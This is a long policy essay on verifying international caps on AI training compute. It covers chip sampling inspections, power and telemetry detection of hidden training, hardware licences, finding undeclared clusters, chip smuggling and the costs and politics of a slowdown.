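Re-running takes much less compute than the original training because inspectors repeat only a sample of it. If the company saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 45 of the stretches between them would take 4.5% of the original compute, or 12 days on 100 H100s. The results will rarely match exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, up to a limit that someone has to set.

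At full speed, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP needs 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the month's total, so inspectors must account for more than 96% of the capacity to rule it out. If the company overstated the chip-hours it needed for customers by 5%, it would have 324,000 to spare. To notice this, inspectors need to know how efficiently the company could have done its declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that as an open problem.

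The company could also break the cap by training its declared model for another 10^23 FLOP, which takes only 0.4% of the month's capacity. Accounting is unlikely to be precise enough to catch this, so inspectors would have to detect the violation from the snapshots. A snapshot from the extra training would match none of the stretches the company had declared.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

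Much of this regime goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips save snapshots, developers keep a full record of each training run, and governments track chips from the factory. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, compare the saved hashes with the company's records, and look for signs of tampering.

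If a company misuses a fraction f of its chips and inspectors check n at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the company in the example secretly trains a model on 500 of its 10,000 chips, so f is 5%. The chance that 45 checks all miss those chips is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting the training.

| Share of chips misused | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
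|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a misused chip whenever they check one. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would save none in a month, and the inspectors would need 48 checks instead of 45. If they recognised only half the misused chips they checked, they would need 91. If the chips' records were false and nobody could tell, no number of checks would help.

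A violator with more chips to choose from can hide a run of a given size among a larger number of innocent ones. Shavit's formula gives these numbers of checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run on H100s:

| Limit | Checks among 100,000 chips | Checks among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 750 | 76,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 7,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Run not possible in 30 days | 750 |

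Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police a limit of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 checks per inspector a year. On the same assumptions, MIRI's cap would need about 2,300 inspectors. The world already has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to an Epoch AI count cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, so more inspectors could be needed.

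These figures are for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit could come from a legal run. To catch a violator sooner, inspectors would have to set a lower threshold and check more chips.

Shavit's design had unsolved problems. Chips would need firmware (built-in software) that saves snapshots and that the owner can't replace. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no simple way to tell which jobs were training. Until someone found one, he suggested letting owners exempt some of their chips, but inspectors could not use the scheme to verify what those chips were doing.

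*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system built around part of this idea. It saves hashes of intermediate states while a company fine-tunes a model for a client. The client picks some layers and training steps, and AFTUNE reruns them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the processor's owner can't look into. This can show that the company did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else.

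### What is ready to use?

Baker and colleagues likewise say inspectors must check both that declared work is what the company says it is and that no undeclared work took place. They propose six layers of evidence. Three are security features inside the chips, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

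Two other reports cover similar ground. Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements. They deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary by a think tank whose staff contributed. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the measures in the three reports:

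| Measure | Proposed by | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | All three | Works today |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All three | Works today, but nobody knows how well |
| Network taps and power sensors | All three | Needs development, but can fit existing chips |
| Cryptographic proof of training | All three | Needs development |
| Re-running declared work | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Needs development and a computer both sides trust |
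| Limits on connections between chips | Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Needs development; limits inside the chip need new chips |
| Licences that chips enforce | Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Needs development and probably new chips |
| Secure records kept by the chip | All three | Needs development; less secure chips may need replacing |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that using several would compensate if some failed. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 88%. But a government that controls a company's staff, buildings and equipment might defeat several layers at once, so the real benefit would be smaller.

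Scher and Thiergart think governments could make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. If inspectors still can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the company can switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the reliable last resort. While the chips are off, the company can't use them for legal work either.

### Telling training from inference

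Many rules let a company run models for customers (inference) but forbid or limit training, so inspectors need to tell the two apart. Training differs physically from inference because the chips must also calculate how to adjust the model's parameters and then update them. In a large training run, thousands of chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly.

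Four papers from 2026 tested whether inspectors could use these signs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different jobs on nine chip models. They built a classifier to recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. An owner who controls the software can falsify a chip's own readings but not the probe's.

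*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured the current into an H200 but used no examples of forbidden work. It recorded the chip doing its declared jobs and raised an alarm when the current looked different from those recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the rhythm of training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre.

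| Study | Undisguised training | Weakest result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of all jobs classified correctly | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of all jobs classified correctly | 48%, or 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | All training detected | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of runs detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

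The results are encouraging because disguising a training run makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, the only disguise that worked well required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model, judging by small training runs. A violator would therefore need more chips or more time, and either would give inspectors a better chance of noticing.

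Kimpson's method has a serious weakness because it depends entirely on the first recordings. If they include hidden training, the monitor may treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Leaving out a legal job is easier to notice, because the alarm then goes off constantly. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but this doesn't expose every kind of corruption in the recordings, so they would have to control the chip while making them.

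False alarms are also a problem at a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legal work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could investigate only when many chips triggered alarms at once, as they would during a large training run, but nobody has yet tested this.

Even a perfect detector of training would miss some of the compute that goes into a model, because some of it is inference. A teacher model does inference when it generates training data, and reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. Suppose a developer has a model make ten attempts at each problem and trains it on the best one. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation uses 20 units of compute for every 6 of training. The detector would identify less than a quarter of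 the total as training.

### Can a power meter measure total compute?

Inspectors could meter the energy that chips use, but the same reading can fit very different amounts of work because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the most energy-intensive operations on an A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of differences in number format.

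They calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the most work the machine could do in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. They also constructed a schedule that hid a share of at least 0.41. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059.

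If the same shares held for 10,000 H100s over 30 days, the hidden work could be:

| What inspectors have | Hidden work they can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Power meter, worst case | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power meter with all the added restrictions | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Both are above MIRI's cap, so inspectors could not enforce that cap at this site with power readings alone. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, because even with 100,000 chips, a company limited to the lower share would need more than five years to exceed it.

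### Building the rule into the chip

Chips could also enforce a limit themselves, as Aguirre's metered licences would require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuits disable the chip until a regulator sends a signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A milder version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

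Another approach limits the connections between chips, which hinders training more than inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. At 40% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s would need about 626 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 229 days to reach 10^24. Connection limits therefore work better for enforcing a high cap than a low one. They may also become less effective, because start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over the ordinary internet.

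*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. The processors on many chips could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP" without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, such as by blocking a large run until several governments approved it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

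Such devices would make a cap much easier to enforce, but they would require trust in the devices and in whoever makes and controls them. Anyone who extracted a secret key could sign false statements. A chip's designer or manufacturer might also hide a flaw in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single way to rule this out against a capable opponent. Whoever controls the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, the whole design would be published, and changes to the rules could require agreement from a group of states. That would help protect against abuse by one government, though a country outside the group would still depend on its members.

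Timing is another difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure metering in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so chips with it might not be common until five and a half to eight years after work began. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

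A device doesn't have to withstand every attack if inspectors can see that someone attacked it. Most physical attacks damage a chip visibly, according to Shavit, so random inspections could back up weaker seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors also use.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Inspections could expose a company's models, code and data to rivals, and governments have similar worries about military systems. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make rules credible without exposing these secrets.

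Much of this checking relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. The company keeps its files and gives inspectors only the hashes, so it can't change the files later without being detected. When inspectors choose a stretch of training to check, the company loads the files onto a computer in a building that both sides guard. The inspectors learn whether the result matched, and both sides make sure that nothing else leaves. Baker and colleagues list building such computers as unfinished work. Mathematical proofs that reveal only the answer would make the shared building unnecessary, but Shavit found them far too slow for large training runs.

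Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would apply the same method to a data centre's connection with the outside world. It would hash all traffic in and out and remove places where someone could hide a message. The design develops an idea from Harack and colleagues, who call such a boundary a "digital perimeter". An optical splitter would let the company see everything that reached the inspectors and confirm that it was only hashes. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind a random sample of the hashes. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

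Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, provided that physical inspections ruled out other connections, but it would not stop the work itself. The company would also have to store all the traffic for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

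Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. A company might therefore accept a slow meter on the whole building but refuse fast probes on each chip. The method tested on a simulated data centre needs only two readings a second, which makes it attractive despite its lower accuracy.

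### Which limits are easiest to verify?

A limit on peak speed is the easiest to verify. Inspectors can already count the chips, look up their speed and check how they connect. A limit on how fast one AI system runs, such as Aguirre's, is harder to verify because inspectors must know which copies of a model influence one another. Network taps could show which chips exchange data, but two agents can also share results through stored files.

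How hard it is to verify a limit on duration depends on what the company may continue to do. If all the chips must stop, a simple power meter is enough. If inference may continue, inspectors have to distinguish it from training, but a training run lasting weeks gives them many chances to do so. To verify a maximum run length, they also have to recognise when a new run continues an old one. Snapshots would help, since the new run would start from parameters that the old one produced.

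Total compute is harder to verify, because inspectors must add up work over months, rule out hidden work and attribute all of it to the right model. Violations of a higher cap are much easier to detect. A run above 10^27 FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for months, and inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting it with existing methods. A violation of a 10^24 FLOP cap could be smaller than the margin of error in their accounting. No sensor can show whether the training data came from a teacher model in another building, so inspectors would also need records of the data's origin.

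To enforce a cap on the share of compute used for research, auditors would need to know what each job is for. An agent that fixes a customer's program and one that fixes the company's own training code perform the same kinds of operation, so auditors can't tell them apart from power readings. They would have to sample the company's job logs. If research took 15% of the compute, they could estimate that share to within about two percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 jobs, weighted by the compute each used. Getting within one point would take nearly 5,000 jobs. This assumes that the company keeps honest logs and that auditors classify each job correctly, which may require them to read confidential code or customers' conversations. SB 27's independent checks would face this problem from the start.

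Staff are a better source of evidence than sensors about what declared chips are doing. A company that mislabelled a large part of its research would need many employees to keep quiet, and any of them could report it. This check will weaken as AI agents take over more of the work and fewer people know how the chips are being used.

To verify a waiting period, inspectors need to know when training ended and how the company used the model afterwards. The date is fairly easy to check, since a company can register a hash of the finished model, and any further training would change the hash. Checking how the company used the model is about as hard as checking a research share. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the research agents' work with the older model that the company said it had used. If the outputs didn't match, the company might have used the new model too early. Without records of that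 work, inspectors would have only 14 days to catch a breach of Anthropic's waiting period, because the same use would be allowed after that.

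## Could hidden computing clusters be found?

Inspectors can use cameras, meters and re-run calculations to detect violations only at data centres they know about. A government or company could evade a cap by training its model on undeclared chips, so enforcing a cap also depends on how well inspectors can find those chips.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as better methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Inspectors check monitored chips one by one and can have them switched off if doubts remain, so a lower limit makes monitoring more expensive but no less reliable. New chips come from a few factories, regardless of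 the size of the cluster they end up in. But a smaller hidden cluster is harder to find because it uses less electricity, gives off less heat, employs fewer people and fits into many more ordinary buildings.

### Tracking new chips

Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. Officials could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they lost track of too many chips, governments could halt production at those few plants.

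Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a country to build a secret chip factory. Even if it became feasible, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to work as one. Tracking would also stop the number of hidden chips from growing, and those already hidden would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

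Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips before governments agree on a cap, and long public negotiations would give them time to do so.

### Chips already in use

Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' research and press reports to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

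Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that the census groups together and 3.4 million to other owners. Most of these chips are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the other owners include smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work.

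That remainder is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the April 2026 correction of an error in how the census handled Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the total amount that might be missing.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had identified facilities that housed only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its researchers found the facilities mostly through news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images, so inspectors with legal powers and secret intelligence should be able to find more.

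However, Epoch AI looked mainly for large sites, few of which anyone was trying to hide, and says its list omits many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW). It also knows much less about China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of public sources. A treaty between the United States and China would need much better information about Chinese sites.

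### What satellites and electricity records show

Analysts recognise a large AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
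| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers would look odd at a building that size. One hundred fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail. The result would be the same if the classifier could find anything above 4 MW, or about 4,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be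 able to find smaller sites.

The limit could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

Electricity records offer a second clue, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW. A 0.1 MW cluster could also be hidden among the millions of moderately sized American businesses. Inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get electricity records, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

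All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say they studied concealment only briefly.

### Which caps could a hidden cluster break?

At 40% utilisation, hidden clusters would reach the proposed caps in these times:

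| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

If governments want at least a year to discover a forbidden run and stop it, they would have to find every cluster large enough to finish the run within a year. For Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, that means clusters of more than 80,000 H100s, eight times the smallest size that satellites can probably detect. The threshold falls to 800 chips for the 10^25 cap and to 80 for MIRI's cap of 10^24, few enough to fit into the shipping container. Satellites that found every cluster above 10,000 chips could support a cap of about 1.2 × 10^26.

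A stricter cap therefore leaves a wider safety margin but is much harder to enforce. The difficulty of enforcement alone is not a good reason to choose a high cap. With 10,000 hidden chips, a violator can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year whatever the law allows. Raising the cap to 10^27 would make that run legal and let every other developer do the same openly. Anyone who thinks a model trained with that much computation could be catastrophic should prefer the low cap, even if enforcement is imperfect.

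However, the reward for cheating is greater under the low cap. After a year, the violator's model would have 125 times as much training compute as MIRI's draft allows, but only an eighth of what Aguirre's cap allows. Governments that accepted the low cap would therefore need much stronger evidence that their rivals were not hiding anything.

Aguirre's advantage in detection may also be temporary. If training efficiency triples each year and governments lower his cap to match, the clusters they have to find shrink at the same rate. After two years, governments would have to find clusters of about 9,000 chips, which is below the size satellites can reliably detect.

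### Training across many small sites

A violator might not need to put all the chips in one place, but an ordinary training run is hard to spread out. All the chips have to wait if one fails, and Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Ordinary internet connections are also far too slow for the chips' constant exchange of results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

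Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, then send the others a compressed summary of what changed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used such a method for what was then the largest pre-training run over the internet. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier project with a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%.

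The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's cap and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, one would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP about three months after *Covenant-72B* appeared, and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 after about two and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue long enough for such projects to catch up with the leading companies this decade, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. The best precedent it cites is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have performed about 2 × 10^25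 operations in 100 days, which is 20 times MIRI's cap but a fiftieth of Aguirre's.

Spreading a training run over more sites also makes it less effective. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training an equally good model in a single data centre.

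Exempting sites with up to 16 H100s from inspection protects a high cap much better than a low one. A violator would need about 5,000 such sites to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, and the model would be worse than one trained in a single data centre. Five sites would be enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Halving the permitted size to eight chips would only raise that number to ten, and many more small owners would face inspection.

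MIRI's draft would count such sites as a single cluster and forbid these runs. But its 25-gigabit test for fast connections would not detect them, because the *Covenant-72B* run was designed for upload speeds about 1/200 as fast. Inspectors would have to discover that sites small enough to be legal individually were working together.

Barnett suggests that internet providers could help spot suspicious traffic, though he thinks skilled violators might avoid notice. The draft's memory limit works best when every site has to hold the whole model, but a company called Pluralis Research has already split an eight-billion-parameter model so that each site holds only part of it.

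The public projects do not show that anyone could keep such a run secret. *Covenant-72B* was open to anyone with suitable chips, and its participants coordinated through a public blockchain. A government that owned all the sites could keep the secret more easily and wouldn't need to recruit strangers.

Large companies may also divide training among several big data centres to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across a dozen sites with 10 gigawatts in total. Sites of that size are easy to find, so inspectors would mainly have to add up the compute from all of them.

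*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Mueller's more sceptical view that controlling AI compute would require controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. That point may already be close for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but evading detection under a cap of 10^27 would take either thousands of secret sites or much better methods.

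### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls on advanced chips have already tested how well governments can control where chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

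Epoch AI reached its estimate of smuggled computing power in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by court cases and press investigations, and adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The second estimated how many Chinese dealers sold restricted chips and how many each sold, which gave 700,000. The first method depends heavily on a guess that about 25% of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

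Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest known case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme.

Even small smuggling cases would matter under a low cap. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida prosecution over a fake property company that allegedly helped send 400 A100s to China. At 40% utilisation, those chips could pass MIRI's cap in less than eight months but would need more than 600 years to reach Aguirre's.

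A treaty should do better than export controls, because chips would have registered locations and China would help enforce the rules. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the sales records that investigators normally follow. The Chinese government might therefore be unable to find them all, or to convince the United States that it had. Dealers would also become harder to find. Many now advertise openly because reselling restricted chips is legal within China, but they would stop if a treaty made unregistered chips illegal.

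### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images and electricity records with sales records, intelligence work, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit suspicious undeclared sites. These methods complement one another. For example, satellite images may reveal a hundred suspicious buildings, and inspectors may learn from an employee's tip which one to visit.

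Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large sites. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting a secret cluster in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 200 employees has an 87% chance of being reported that year, and a site with ten has a 10% chance. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening to punish anyone who talked.

Intelligence agencies might also notice if a government recruited leading AI researchers for a secret programme, as Barnett suggests. Such recruitment could reveal even a small cluster, but a violator repeating known methods may need only competent engineers rather than leading researchers.

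Secret military sites are a harder problem. A government could keep its promise and still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a base that contained AI chips. The rival would then have to decide whether to trust that government. Under MIRI's cap, even a room with 80 chips would justify suspicion.

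## What would a limit cost, and would governments accept it?

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit perfectly, governments would still have to adopt it and keep it in force. Their citizens would wait longer for the benefits of better AI, and their companies would give up profits, perhaps while rivals carried on.

### Delayed benefits and idle chips

Supporters of slowing down concede that people would suffer from the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

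A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year. If a limit delayed cures for the diseases behind a tenth of those deaths by one year, about six million people would die who might have lived longer. But if the limit also lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million of the people alive today, on average. Someone who thinks the risk is several per cent and that a year of research would noticeably reduce it therefore has reason to accept the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible or that researchers would waste the year has strong reason to reject it. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if the limit exempted medical AI, as MIRI's draft treaty might.

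The economic cost is harder to estimate, because economists disagree even about the value of the AI that people already use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses one study. The study estimated that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points by August 2024, a sevenfold range. A training cap would preserve that gain, since people could keep using existing models. It would sacrifice only the extra gain from future models, which is even less certain.

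Companies would lose much less if they could switch their chips to other work. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. If the chips last five years, a developer that uses 64% of them for research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would lose about $400 million of their value if a pause left the research chips idle for a year. It could recover some of this by selling the computing power to customers, though prices would fall if every developer did so at once.

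Shareholders could lose far more than the value of the chips, because AI companies' share prices depend on expected growth. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic described a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A permanent cap could put much of that market out of reach. A one-year delay would mostly postpone the income, but investors might doubt that the delay would end on time.

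Preparing for a limit is cheap by comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 proposals for preparing in 2026. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It also cites an estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign spies. Together, these cost less than a sixth as much as the 100,000 chips.

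### Secrets and power

Companies and armed forces would also have to let outsiders inspect their computers. IFP thinks an international agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, because less intrusive ways of checking compliance are not ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on these methods. IFP warns that without better tools, an agreement to slow AI could in practice stop it.

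Whoever grants permission to train a model gains power over the companies that need that permission. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. A slowdown on Anthropic's terms might protect its lead. This is a good reason to keep companies from deciding how fast AI development goes, but it doesn't count against a limit set by elected legislators. Karpf himself thinks an unregulated race will produce the worst outcomes.

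Governments can abuse such power too, for example by refusing permission to a company that criticises them. IFP therefore wants policymakers to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. But power could also become concentrated if governments set no limit. If one company automated its research, the models it used internally might become far more capable than those it sold. A waiting period like the one in SB 27 would work against this, since customers could use a new model before the company's own researchers could.

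### Can one country slow down alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Countries may face the same problem. IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities and has about ten times as much AI computing power.

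An eight-month lead means that China, at its normal pace, would need eight months to reach the current American level. If the United States slowed to a fraction u of its normal pace and China moved at a fraction c of its own, China would draw level after:

8 ÷ (c − u) months

| China's pace | If the United States stops | If the United States halves its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 16 months |
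| 75% | 11 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 16 months | Never |

Lifland and colleagues argue that China would slow down as well. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, and would learn less from them if the American models were weaker. The models and methods that spies could steal would also be less advanced.

IFP cites an estimate from American industry that preventing this kind of distillation could extend the American lead by about seven months. If that is right, Chinese companies owe a large part of their progress to American models. The estimate may be too high, because the companies that supplied it want protection from copying.

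Even if the estimate is accurate, the reply has a weakness. Chinese companies could keep learning from today's best American models until their own were as good, so they would slow down only when they had nearly caught up. An American limit would therefore do more to stop China from pulling ahead than to stop it from catching up. A rule that moved chips from research to serving customers might even give Chinese companies more output to copy.

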